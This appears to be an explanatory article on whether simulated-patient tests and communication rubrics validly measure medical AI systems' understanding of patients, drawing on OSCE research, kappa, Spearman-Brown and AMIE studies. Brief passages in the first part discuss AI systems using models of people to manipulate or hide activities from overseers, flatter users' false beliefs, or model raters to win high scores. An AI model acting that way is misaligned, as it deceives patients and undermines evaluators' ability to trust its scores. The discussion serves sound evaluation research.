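# Validity of simulated patients and communication rubrics for scoring AI clinical conversations

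## What these tests measure and what they are used to claim

Simulated-patient testing assesses clinical communication. The candidate talks to a simulated patient, which can be a person or a computer program, and a rater marks the conversation against a rubric, a written set of criteria with points or scale levels attached. Medical schools have long examined students this way, using patient actors, people trained to portray a patient consistently. Developers and researchers now test medical AI systems this way too, often replacing the actor with a patient simulator (a language model instructed to play a patient) and the human rater with a judge model (another language model that applies the rubric).

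Users may read the score from such a test narrowly, as a record of what the system did in those conversations, or more broadly, as showing that the system understands patients.

A 54-year-old woman tells an AI model acting as a doctor that her heart has been racing at night and that her father died of a heart attack at her age. The model replies, "That must be frightening," and asks how long the episodes last. The rubric gives a point for acknowledging the patient's emotions, so the model earns it. The model may have inferred from the remark about her father that she expects to die as he did. Or it may have learned from its training text that such a reply usually follows a mention of a symptom and a death in the family, in which case it would have said the same to any patient who mentioned both.

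Now suppose she is not frightened. Her husband made the appointment, and she is worried that a heart diagnosis would end her job as a bus driver. The reply is wrong about her but still earns the point. A model inferring her state of mind could have made the same mistake, since the father is a reasonable clue, but it would have grounds to revise that inference once she dismissed the remark.

Inferring this particular woman's fear requires human modelling, which means representing a person's beliefs, feelings and aims and using that to predict or influence what the person does. The learned sentence is an example of surface conformity, or producing the phrases and steps that a rubric rewards without representing the particular patient's state of mind. Human modelling is close to what psychologists call theory of mind, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the ability to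 infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning.

Medical knowledge, politeness and warmth are easy to mistake for an understanding of what a patient believes. A doctor who knows that an overactive thyroid can cause palpitations may have no idea what a patient believes about hers. A polite doctor is courteous to every patient, whatever the patient thinks. Warmth can even reduce accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including agreeing with users' false beliefs. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

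Human modelling, as defined above, does not require felt empathy or any other feeling; a swindler may be very good at it. *AI Awareness* (2025) likewise points out that an AI system that understands human psychology can exploit it without having any emotions. A test of human modelling therefore does not show whether the system feels anything.

### Why anyone would want to detect human modelling

A doctor who realises that a patient thinks insulin causes blindness can predict that the patient won't fill the prescription, and can raise the subject. In AI safety, however, some researchers regard the same ability to infer beliefs and predict behaviour as a hazard.

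In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged their field to put more work into advanced AI systems that do not rely on models of people. Their term is broader than human modelling as used above, since it includes any learned model of human preferences and any imitation of human thinking. They were partly worried about manipulation. A system can more easily hide its activities from its overseers, or look for gaps in their security, if it has a good psychological model of them and can predict which mistakes they are likely to make. They wrote that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a modest error in building a system meant to model people could produce one that manipulates them.

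Kumar and Garrabrant also argued that an AI system is harder to check if it has a model of people. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network and people inspect the design before it is built. If the system knows about transport but nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the design may look good because it suits the inspectors. They compared this to a student who revises from past papers. As the student's mark rises, it may become a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

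Later work raises at least the first worry too. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, lists theory of mind among the capabilities a model needs to deceive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes it among capabilities relevant to losing control of AI systems. It is much less clear that doing without human models is a workable answer. Kumar and Garrabrant said their own arguments were not decisive. They conceded that a system without human models is hard to put to good use, and that even abstract puzzles reveal some information about the people who set them. Another objection is that if people supervise how a system reasons, and not only its results, the system will learn about people from the supervision.

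Anyone who tries to build a system with few or no models of people will need to check whether it developed them anyway. A conversation test might serve as that audit. A developer could train a diagnostic system as far as possible on physiology and drug data, then run it through consultations with simulated patients and look for signs that it tracks what the patients believe. Nobody appears to have published such an audit.

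In the nearest published work, *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) argue that safety evaluations should measure theory of mind. They start from developmental psychology, where most research on the subject has taken place, rather than from clinical conversation. Across a series of open-weight models, they found that reading comprehension had improved without a comparable improvement in theory of mind. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

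The transit example also shows a problem with the audit. A system that models people may model the raters and give them what they like to see. Its high score would then come from modelling a person, but that person would be the rater rather than the patient.

### From a conversation to a claim

Each test has four parts: the simulated patient, the system under test, the rubric, and the rater, who may be a physician, the patient actor or a judge model. The score depends on all four. Any system can score well on perceptiveness if the simulated patient mentions worries without being asked, or on kindness if the rater is lenient.

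Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score, so no test is valid in itself. In *The argument-based approach to validity*, Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) trace this view through the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the measurement profession's reference work, to the theorist Michael Kane. Kane drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of practical argument. In Kane's approach, anyone who interprets a score makes a claim that rests on assumptions, and each assumption needs evidence.

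Kane sorted the assumptions into a chain of four inferences. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) sets them out for simulation in medical training, and the bus driver's consultation can illustrate each one.

Scoring is the inference from the conversation to the mark. It assumes that the rubric captures what matters in the performance and that the rater applied it properly. Here the rater applied it properly, but the rubric was flawed because it gave a point for naming an emotion whether or not the patient felt it.

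Generalization is the inference from the mark to performance on similar cases. One consultation about palpitations reveals little about how the model would handle a teenager with asthma or a man who distrusts vaccines. Test designers therefore sample many cases and check how much scores vary between them. *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* describes the aim as a set of stations and items that represents the "universe" of possible ones.

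Extrapolation is the inference from performance on simulated cases to behaviour with real patients. Cook and Hatala note that assessors seldom care about performance in a simulation for its own sake. They look for evidence such as realistic conditions and a correlation between test scores and measures taken in practice.

The last inference, which Kane called implications, leads to a decision, such as admitting the system to a clinic. Claims about an underlying ability also belong at this end of the chain. "The model understands its patients" is a much stronger claim than "the model does well with its patients" and needs its own evidence, because surface conformity might produce the same good results.

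Two users of the same score can therefore need different evidence. A hospital might reasonably buy a system because its patients return for treatment more often, without asking how the system achieves this. A safety auditor needs to know how, and a study of patient outcomes would not show it. This is why Cook and Hatala advise assessors to write down how they intend to interpret and use a score before collecting evidence, and then to test the most doubtful assumptions first. Few assessors have been this methodical. A 2013 review that Cook and Hatala cite found over 400 studies of simulation-based assessments of health professionals, with serious and frequent shortcomings in the validity evidence.

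### Missing the target and rewarding something else

A construct is an abstract quality, such as depression or clinical skill, that no instrument can measure directly. The psychologist Samuel Messick described two general ways in which a test of a construct can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the test misses part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct.

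Both underrepresentation and irrelevant variance occur in the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, in which examiners mark candidates at a series of timed stations, often with patient actors. *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE* gives too few cases as an example of underrepresentation, and badly trained patient actors and consistently harsh or lenient examiners as examples of irrelevant variance. Candidates can add to the problem through surface conformity. According to *Formative Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs) as an Assessment Tool*, students tend to concentrate on the marking checklist for common scenarios to pick up marks.

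In a test of human modelling, underrepresentation would occur if the rubric covered sympathetic remarks but had no item for whether the system found out what the patient believed. The bus driver's fear for her job would then have no effect on the score. Irrelevant variance would occur if, for instance, a system gained points for fluent English or for a format that the judge model happens to score higher.

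Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such problems in general AI benchmarks by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If benchmarks measure what their makers intend, two benchmarks of the same concept should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and benchmarks of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity). The results often did not fit this pattern. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing frequently agreed only weakly, and some benchmarks agreed more closely with others of the same format than with others of the same concept. The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias.

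A weak correlation does not by itself show that a benchmark is flawed, since two researchers may define bias differently and each measure it well. Desai and colleagues also excluded anything that was longer than a single exchange or needed human raters, so their results do not bear directly on simulated consultations. Their results do show that a benchmark's name is poor evidence of what it measures, and using longer conversations does not obviously solve that problem.

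### Reliability and kappa

Reliability is the consistency of a score across raters, cases and occasions. For agreement between raters, researchers commonly report kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the general formula:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

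Suppose two raters read 100 conversations and record whether the doctor model acknowledged the patient's emotion. Both say yes to 82, both say no to 2, and each says yes to 8 that the other marks no. They agree on 84 of the 100 conversations. But each rater says yes 90 times, and two raters who said yes at random 90% of the time would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the conversations. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

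If both raters instead say yes to 42 conversations and no to another 42, with the same 16 disagreements, raw agreement is still 84%. But each rater now says yes half the time, so chance agreement falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.68. High raw agreement therefore shows very little when almost every system produces the expected phrase. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. If each rater is assumed to toss a fair coin, p<sub>e</sub> is 0.5 in the first example too, and its kappa rises from 0.11 to 0.68. A reported kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

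High reliability does not make an interpretation valid. Two raters could agree perfectly that the model said "That must be frightening," but their agreement would establish only that the model said it. Cook and Hatala draw a medical parallel with the prostate-specific antigen test. The test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to needless biopsies and often fails to improve the outcome.

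### The case for validating medical benchmarks

Many benchmark makers do not address validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition at all, and slightly under half had no reported argument or evidence for their construct validity.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that researchers should test medical benchmarks before using them to test models, and that hospital records make this possible. Of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years, 60% relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. These exams serve as a proxy for readiness in people, on whom they have been refined for decades. Alaa and colleagues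 argued that there is no strong reason to expect the proxy to hold for a language model.

As a proof of concept, they examined MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. They classified the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis, then searched a large academic medical centre's records for ten progress notes in which a physician's assessment and plan contained the same drug or diagnosis. Seven models attempted both the questions and the matched cases. The last column below gives each model's accuracy on cases matched to questions it answered correctly. If MedQA predicted clinical performance perfectly, every figure in that column would be 1.

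| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases, given a correct MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLLama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

When a model answered an exam question correctly, its accuracy on the matching hospital cases was 1 to 14 percentage points higher than its accuracy on hospital cases generally, so the exam had some predictive value, though not much. The exam was worse at ranking models. Alaa and colleagues describe a modest correlation, but the rank correlation across these seven models works out to roughly zero. They also say GPT-4 came first on MedQA, but PMY MedLLama scored higher in their own figures.

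MedQA also focused on diagnosis more than treatment, and its tidy case descriptions contained far fewer medical concepts than real notes, which are full of details irrelevant to the decision.

The experiment has weaknesses, several of which Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital cases, which lowers its figure for reasons that may have little to do with knowledge. Some of the drop also reflects the format, because only the exam supplies answer options. Treating two cases as alike because they share a correct answer is crude. The models are now several generations old, so the figures do not show what current systems can do. But the procedure works for any model and could be repeated at any hospital with usable records.

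Alaa and colleagues argue that a score from a simulated consultation needs the same kind of evidence behind it as an exam score, because simulations are "essentially just other forms of constructed tests". Simulated conversation still looks like an improvement on multiple choice, and they treat one such framework, by Johri and colleagues, as an effort to improve construct validity, since it tests history-taking and open-ended questioning.

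## Patient actors and communication checklists in the examination of doctors

Medical schools have gathered this kind of evidence about human candidates for decades. In 1963 Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, trained someone to play a paraplegic patient with multiple sclerosis, including the findings on physical examination. He also wrote a checklist for the actor to record how the student had done. In 1970 Paula Stillman, at the University of Arizona, had local actors play the mothers of imaginary children. Her students never saw a child and had to work out possible diagnoses from what the mother told them, a position similar to a chatbot's.

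In older clinical examinations, a result depended partly on which patient and examiner the candidate happened to get. Ronald Harden and colleagues proposed the OSCE as a remedy in the *British Medical Journal* in 1975. Every candidate goes round the same circuit of stations, usually spending five to ten minutes at each, with a different examiner at every station. The examiner normally records on a checklist whether each listed act occurred, and often adds a global rating, a single judgement of overall quality. The Medical Council of Canada put patient actors into a licensing examination in 1993. The United States followed in 1998 for foreign graduates and in 2004 for its own, but the American examination ended in 2021.

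In an examination, the actor must play the same patient for every candidate, so they learn a script that covers the medical history, the emotions to show, what to volunteer and what to hold back until asked. *Assessing communication quality of consultations in primary care* (Burt, Abel and colleagues, 2014) describes how experienced actors prepared for filmed consultations about statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. They received a detailed written role, with notes on how to respond to questions, and rehearsed it before filming. In one of the two roles, the patient questioned the proposed treatment more assertively than in the other.

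Trainers check an actor's accuracy by watching performances, live or on video, and comparing what the actor said and withheld with the script. They need to keep checking because performances drift. Actors pick up medical knowledge from the candidates they meet. Examiners interviewed for *OSCE rater cognition* said that patients become too compliant as they get used to the format, and that their answers can vary over a day. Many cases include a hidden concern, meaning a fear, mistaken belief or practical obstacle that affects the patient's decisions but that the patient does not mention at first. An actor who has become too helpful may volunteer this concern, which would spoil a test of human modelling.

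### The Calgary-Cambridge guide

Examiners also need an account of what good communication is. Jonathan Silverman, Suzanne Kurtz and Juliet Draper wrote the best-known one, the Calgary-Cambridge guide to the medical interview. By 2014 over half of British medical schools were using it, and so were teachers in North America and the rest of Europe.

The Calgary-Cambridge guide divides a consultation into five tasks, done roughly in order, and two threads that run throughout. Bradford VTS, a training scheme for general practitioners, lists all 71 skills from the 2004 edition in its copy of the guide, *CALGARY-CAMBRIDGE MODEL*.

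| Part of the guide | Skills listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1: initiating the session | 7 | Greets the patient and gets the patient's name; listens to the opening statement without interrupting; asks whether there is anything else |
| Task 2: gathering information | 11 | Moves from open to closed questions; picks up verbal and non-verbal cues; explores the patient's ideas about the cause, worries, expectations and the effect on daily life |
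| Task 3: physical examination | None | Explaining the examination and asking permission come under the relationship thread |
| Task 4: explanation and planning | 20, plus 15 for particular situations | Finds out what the patient already knows; gives information in small pieces and checks understanding; relates explanations to the patient's own ideas and worries; offers choices |
| Task 5: closing the session | 4 | Agrees the next steps; explains what to do if the plan is not working |
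| Thread: providing structure | 4 | Summarises before moving on; tells the patient what is coming next and why |
| Thread: building the relationship | 10 | Makes appropriate eye contact; accepts the patient's views without judging; acknowledges feelings; shares the reasoning behind a question |

Much of this goes beyond good manners. If the AI doctor in the earlier example had asked the bus driver how the palpitations affected her life, it would probably have heard about her job. Following the guide, it would then have related its explanation to that worry, perhaps by discussing which heart conditions stop people driving for a living.

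But a doctor can perform many of the skills without taking in the answers, because a question like "What are you worried about?" is the same for every patient. Dikgomo and Ackerdien (2025), in *Enhancing User-Interviewing During Design Thinking*, show how easily the guide turns into stock phrases. To help design students with no training in interviewing, they wrote out several of the guide's skills as sentences with gaps to fill in. They added a four-step procedure for responding to emotion: look for it, name it, ask about the reason and validate it. Their example of the last step is to tell the speaker that they were perfectly correct to think that way. These templates are sensible help for a nervous beginner, but they also make surface conformity easy, because anyone can fill the gaps from the speaker's last sentence.

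Silverman, Kurtz and Draper wrote the Calgary-Cambridge guide to help people analyse and teach consultations, and it doesn't assign points. Simmenroth-Nayda, Heinemann and colleagues (2014) note in *Psychometric properties of the Calgary Cambridge guides* that guides like this often began as aids to detailed spoken feedback, and that medical schools then adapted them for examinations. This changes students' incentives, because reciting a sympathetic phrase may earn a mark in an examination, whereas in a seminar it gains the student nothing and the tutor can point out that it sounded hollow.

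### The Global Consultation Rating Scale

Burt, Abel and colleagues, including Silverman, turned the guide into the Global Consultation Rating Scale, a form for marking whole consultations. Raters score each of 12 domains as 0 (not done or poor), 1 (adequate) or 2 (good), for a total out of 24. *Discussions about physical activity in general practice*, which used the scale on recorded consultations, lists the domains: initiating the session, problem identification, problem exploration, the patient's perspective, non-verbal communication, developing rapport, providing structure, providing the correct amount and type of information, aiding recall and understanding, incorporating the patient's perspective, planning and shared decision making, and closure.

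The scale does not cover medical content. Burt and colleagues reasoned that communication skills stay the same whatever the complaint, so one form works for any consultation. They also preferred broad domains to an itemised checklist, which may reward thoroughness more than competence.

Only two of the 12 domains are named for the patient's perspective, and together they are worth 4 of the 24 points. A doctor could in principle score zero on both and still reach 20. Some other domains, such as developing rapport, also call for attention to the particular patient, but only a small part of the total measures human modelling.

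Burt and colleagues measured reliability using the statin films, in which 21 general practitioners each saw two patient actors, making 42 consultations. Six general practitioners who taught communication skills attended a two-hour training session, and four of them rated each film. Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.8. The reliability of a consultation's average score was 0.73 with two raters, 0.80 with three and 0.85 with four.

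The most generous rater's scores averaged 1.65 points above the harshest rater's on a ten-point version of the scale. Raters also gave higher scores as they worked, adding over a point after 15 to 20 films. All the conversations were about statins, and Burt and colleagues declined to estimate from them how reliably the scale distinguishes one doctor from another.

Raters agree more on some communication skills than on others. *Codebook for rating clinical communication skills based on the Calgary-Cambridge Guide* reports agreement for each item, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.74 for identifying the problems the patient wants to discuss and 0.59 for expressing concern and willingness to help. The confidence interval for the second item ran from 0.11 to 0.78, so agreement on it could be anywhere from very weak to fairly good.

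### How many stations are enough

A single station is a poor guide to a candidate, who may have met that very case last week or may dislike the actor. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how reliability grows as examiners add stations:

ρ<sub>k</sub> = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of one station and ρ<sub>k</sub> is the reliability of the total over k stations. If the variance of scores at one station is 1, lasting differences between candidates account for ρ of it and error accounts for the remaining 1 − ρ. When examiners add up k stations, the variance from lasting differences is multiplied by k², because the same differences recur at every station. The error variance is multiplied only by k, because errors partly cancel. The reliable share of the total variance is therefore k²ρ / (k²ρ + k(1 − ρ)),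 which simplifies to the formula.

With a single-station reliability of 0.2, ten stations give

(10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.71

and it takes 16 stations to reach 0.8. The formula works for raters as well. A reliability of 0.73 with two raters implies about 0.57 for one, from which the formula predicts 0.80 for three and 0.84 for four, almost exactly what Burt and colleagues report. But extra raters for one conversation only make the score for that conversation more precise. They add no information about how the doctor handles other patients.

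The derivation assumes that the stations are equally good, measure the same thing and have unrelated errors. The calculation is the same whatever they measure, so a verbal habit that earns a point at every station counts as a lasting difference between candidates, like any other. A language model can complete a thousand stations overnight, so a shortage of cases need not limit the reliability of its score.

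### Checklists and global ratings

An experienced doctor may reach a diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions and lose points for skipping the rest of the checklist. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) made this complaint famous, reporting that checklists, unlike global ratings, were not sensitive to growing expertise. A year earlier, Regehr and colleagues had examined 53 surgical residents at eight stations. Experts' global ratings were more consistent across stations than checklists and better reflected the residents' level of training. Having the experts also complete a checklist did not improve their global ratings. However, that examination tested technical skill, not conversation.

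Wood and Pugh later pointed out that medical educators had come to treat the 1999 result as a general rule, though it came from just two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh gave a nine-station examination to internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years, and pooled three sittings to get 27 stations. Only one station showed global ratings rising with training while checklist scores did not. The two rose equally at 13 stations.

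Broader research on simulation-based assessment, most of it on surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation and anaesthesia, also finds a modest gap between checklists and global ratings. Scores on the two correlate at about 0.76. Raters agree with each other about equally well on both, but global ratings are more consistent across stations (0.80, against 0.69 for checklists).

The case against checklists is therefore weaker than commonly thought, at least for telling junior doctors from senior ones. But a doctor who has understood the patient and one who is reciting get the same point on a checklist if they say the same sentence. A global rating at least lets the examiner consider whether the sentence suited this patient, though the doctor's charm can easily sway it.

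In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) argued that better measures of expertise would need a description of how experts interview. To get one, they filmed 14 clinical clerks (students on hospital placements), 14 residents and 14 family physicians, each interviewing two patient actors. Designing a test of human modelling similarly requires finding out what doctors do differently once they understand what a patient believes.

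### Complaints in later practice

The best evidence linking these examinations to real practice comes from Canada. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took the national clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005 patients had filed 1,116 complaints against them with the medical regulators. After investigation, the regulators judged 696 of the complaints valid, and 17.1% of the doctors had at least one valid complaint.

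| Communication score | Doctors | Retained complaints | Per 100 years of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 853 | 236 | 4.26 |
| Second quarter | 847 | 159 | 2.92 |
| Third quarter | 867 | 152 | 2.68 |
| Highest quarter | 857 | 149 | 2.51 |

Doctors in the lowest quarter had roughly one retained complaint per 23 years of practice, compared with one per 40 years in the highest quarter. After adjustment for sex, specialty, country of training and province, their rate was still 1.52 times that of the highest quarter. Most of the difference was between the lowest quarter and everyone else, although a statistical test gave no clear evidence against a straight-line relationship.

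The other two parts of the clinical skills examination, gathering data and solving problems, did not predict complaints. A written test of clinical decision-making predicted them at least as strongly as the communication score did. The written test and the communication score seem to measure different things, because poor communicators still accounted for a further 9.2% of retained complaints after Tamblyn and colleagues adjusted for the written test.

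This result is notable because examiners scored communication in only three or four of the 20 cases. The score's reliability averaged 0.41, or about 0.17 per case by the Spearman-Brown formula. Tamblyn and colleagues advised using 10 to 14 cases for pass-fail decisions, which should raise reliability to between 0.67 and 0.74. They also argued that the score's low reliability had probably led them to underestimate its link with complaints.

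It is much less certain that the score predicted complaints because it captured human modelling. Doctors earned low marks for behaviour that included being condescending, offensive or judgmental and ignoring the patient's responses, and a rude doctor will collect complaints even if he understands his patients perfectly. Complaints are also rare and depend on things that the regulators' files do not record, such as how many patients a doctor sees. The study is good evidence for extrapolation, the step in Kane's chain from simulated cases to real ones, but it was not designed to examine the doctors' thinking.

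### What patients notice

Expert raters and real patients often disagree about the same conversation. For *Rating Communication in GP Consultations* (2016), Burt, Abel and colleagues filmed consultations at English practices with low patient ratings for communication and asked each patient to score the doctor straight afterwards. They picked 56 films, half of them from the least satisfied patients, and had four trained doctors mark each one on the Global Consultation Rating Scale.

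The correlation between patients' and raters' scores was 0.29, or 0.33 after correction for the raters' imperfect reliability. With so few films, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Patients were far more generous, with a median score of 91 out of 100, compared with 4.3 out of 10 for the raters. The two groups tended to agree about good consultations, but 8 of the 19 consultations that raters placed in the bottom third got a patient score of 75 or more.

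Burt and colleagues think the most likely reason is that some patients hold back from criticising their doctor. Patients also know things an observer can't, such as how the doctor treated them last year. Patient actors have no loyalty to the doctor and no shared history, but their ratings don't closely match those of experts either. *How to assess communication skills?* reports a correlation of 0.40 between actors' overall ratings and expert ratings across 135 filmed consultations between students and patient actors.

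None of these scores measures whether the doctor understood the patient correctly. The questionnaire in the 2016 study covered behaviour such as listening, explaining and taking problems seriously. A more direct measure would compare what the patient says she was afraid of with what the doctor thought she was afraid of.

### Performing empathy for the examiner

Students know what the mark sheet contains. In *'I'm sorry to hear that'*, Laughey, Brown and Finn (2020) interviewed 19 physician associate students at two British medical schools. Physician associates do some of a doctor's work after a two-year course. Many of the students felt pushed into making sympathetic statements they did not mean, especially in OSCEs, where they described saying the words to tick a box. One had received negative feedback in a mock examination for showing no empathy in a situation where the student said it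 would not have come naturally. Laughey and colleagues call the discomfort of making insincere statements "empathic dissonance".

The 13 senior medical students and 9 tutors in *Empathy in Medical Education* (Laughey, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) gave a similar account. One student described dropping in a remark about how hard things must be, and supposed this happened quite a lot.

Patient actors in *‘Why didn’t they see my scars?’* also objected that students who bluffed could get more marks than students who showed real concern. One recalled playing a patient who was alone at the clinic and had just learned of a probably fatal illness. The student was so upset that the actor half expected the offer of a lift home, but the actor worried throughout that the student was missing items on the examiner's checklist. *Scenes, symbols and social roles*, based on observations of OSCEs, describes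 a candidate glancing at the examiner while questioning the patient, and a perfunctory reply, with little eye contact, to a patient who mentioned a death in the family.

These small interview and observation studies show that some candidates deliberately say phrases to satisfy the rubric. They don't show how common this is or how many marks it gains. The students who volunteer for an interview about empathy may also be the ones with grievances.

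Nearly all the students' complaints, however, are about insincerity, and an insincere doctor may understand the patient very well. One of the students interviewed in 2020 had watched a professional deal with a patient who was in tears over a cat. The student couldn't identify with the patient, but the professional seemed to understand her exactly, then laughed after she left. The student called this false empathy. The feeling was false, but the professional may still have been good at human modelling. The student with the ready-made remark is closer to surface conformity in the sense used here, because that student would have made the same remark to anybody.

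### From human candidates to language models

Even that student knows what it is like to be frightened, and could probably say whether this patient was. Examiners assume that candidates have this understanding. A 24-year-old has spent a lifetime working out what other people think and want, so the examination only has to sample whether the candidate uses that ability with patients, under time pressure and while thinking about medicine. If the candidate passes, it is reasonable to conclude that they used the ordinary social understanding they already had.

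It is uncertain whether a language model has that ordinary understanding, so an examiner who gives it the same mark for the same words has less reason to draw the same conclusion about it as about a doctor. Alaa and colleagues made the same objection to written licensing exams.

Some of the Calgary-Cambridge skills also mean less when a machine performs them. An accurate summary after ten minutes of talk is decent evidence that a human doctor was listening, but a model has the whole conversation as text, and summarizing text is one of the things it does best. Other skills do not apply to a typed consultation, so a rater using the Global Consultation Rating Scale would have to mark non-verbal communication as not applicable and rescale the remaining 22 points to 24. The Calgary-Cambridge guide is also freely available online, so a model has very likely been trained on it, much as students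 revise from it.

Researchers have already used the Calgary-Cambridge guide to study AI in the role of the patient. In *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation for Teaching Consultation Skills*, Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues (2025) had third-year medical students at Nottingham and Lincoln practise with both a talking patient simulator and actors, in random order. Of 396 students, 378 completed at least one survey, in which they rated their own skills on 11 items based on the guide. Their ratings rose by 1.14 points out of 10 after the simulator and by 1.50 after the actors. The simulator cost about £33 per student and the actors about £62. The software also graded the students against a rubric, but its exact wording is commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check what earned marks. Self-ratings are weak evidence of skill, and the study did not test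 an AI doctor. AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, was rated on forms that follow this tradition of examining doctors, while HealthBench and MedPI use judge models to do the scoring.

An obvious reply is that patients benefit from what a doctor does, whatever the doctor thinks or feels. If a system asks the bus driver about her work and changes its advice accordingly, she is better off whether or not it represents her fear. Examiners have never been able to observe a candidate's thoughts either. The Canadian study supports this view, since a crude score for observed behaviour predicted complaints years later without any theory of what the doctors were thinking.

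For a hospital choosing a system, the reply seems right but incomplete. Tamblyn and colleagues found their link among human doctors, who tend to behave in practice as they do in an examination, and much of it may have come from doctors who were rude or did not listen. Language models are seldom rude. If nearly all of them earn the marks for courtesy, the score will no longer separate good systems from bad ones, and their remaining failings will be of other kinds. Before a hospital could rely on behaviour alone, someone would have to repeat the Canadian study with AI systems, by scoring a range of them on simulated patients, putting them into service and recording what happens to real patients. Even that study would not answer the safety auditor's question.

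## AMIE rated by actors, physicians and clinic patients

Google has done part of such a study with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language-model system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Its researchers first compared AMIE with doctors in simulated consultations. They later tested a newer version with real patients at a Boston clinic, using the same rating forms.

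### The first trial

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a remote OSCE held by text chat. It used 159 scenarios (75 from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from the UK), each with a known correct diagnosis. The 20 patient actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners with OSCE experience. For each scenario, an actor had two chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order. Nobody told the actors which was which, and AMIE and the physicians were instructed not to reveal whether they were human.

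After each chat, the actor filled in a questionnaire. Three specialist physicians from a pool of 33 then rated the transcript, along with the list of diagnoses and the treatment plan that AMIE or the physician had submitted. The specialists were not told who had conducted the consultation, and the analysis used the median of their ratings.

The actors rated AMIE significantly higher than the physicians on 25 of 26 scales, and the specialists did so on 30 of 32. The actors' one exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied in only 46 cases. The specialists found no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians in referring patients on appropriately or avoiding made-up statements. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate than the physicians'.

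These totals are weaker evidence than they appear because the scales are not independent. An actor who preferred one of the two chats overall could have rated it higher on most of the 26 scales. The specialists could see the correct diagnosis, so AMIE's better diagnoses may also have led them to rate its manner more highly.

### The three rating forms

The researchers took their criteria from existing tools for judging doctors. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the trial, reports that they refined these criteria through focus groups and interviews with clinicians and OSCE examiners in four countries. The Boston study used the same three forms, with clinic patients in place of the actors.

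| Form | Original purpose | Sample content | Who filled it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Medical Council (GMC) patient questionnaire | Patient feedback that British doctors collect to keep their licence | Being polite; putting the patient at ease; listening; explaining the condition; seeming honest; keeping information confidential | Actors and clinic patients |
| PACES (Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills) | An examination of the Royal College of Physicians | Takes a thorough family history; explains without jargon; addresses the patient's concerns; checks understanding; shows empathy | Physicians, in full; actors and clinic patients, four items on concerns and welfare |
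| Patient-centred communication form | Based on a review of best practice in medical interviews | Builds rapport; asks for the patient's view of the illness; acknowledges and explores emotions | Physicians, in full; actors and clinic patients, a yes/no checklist on the relationship |

A few of these items come close to measuring human modelling. On the PACES item about the patient's concerns, a doctor who overlooks them gets the lowest mark, and one who "seeks, detects, acknowledges and attempts to address" them gets the highest. If a rater knew that the bus driver feared for her job, a reply about her father's heart attack should lose marks on this item.

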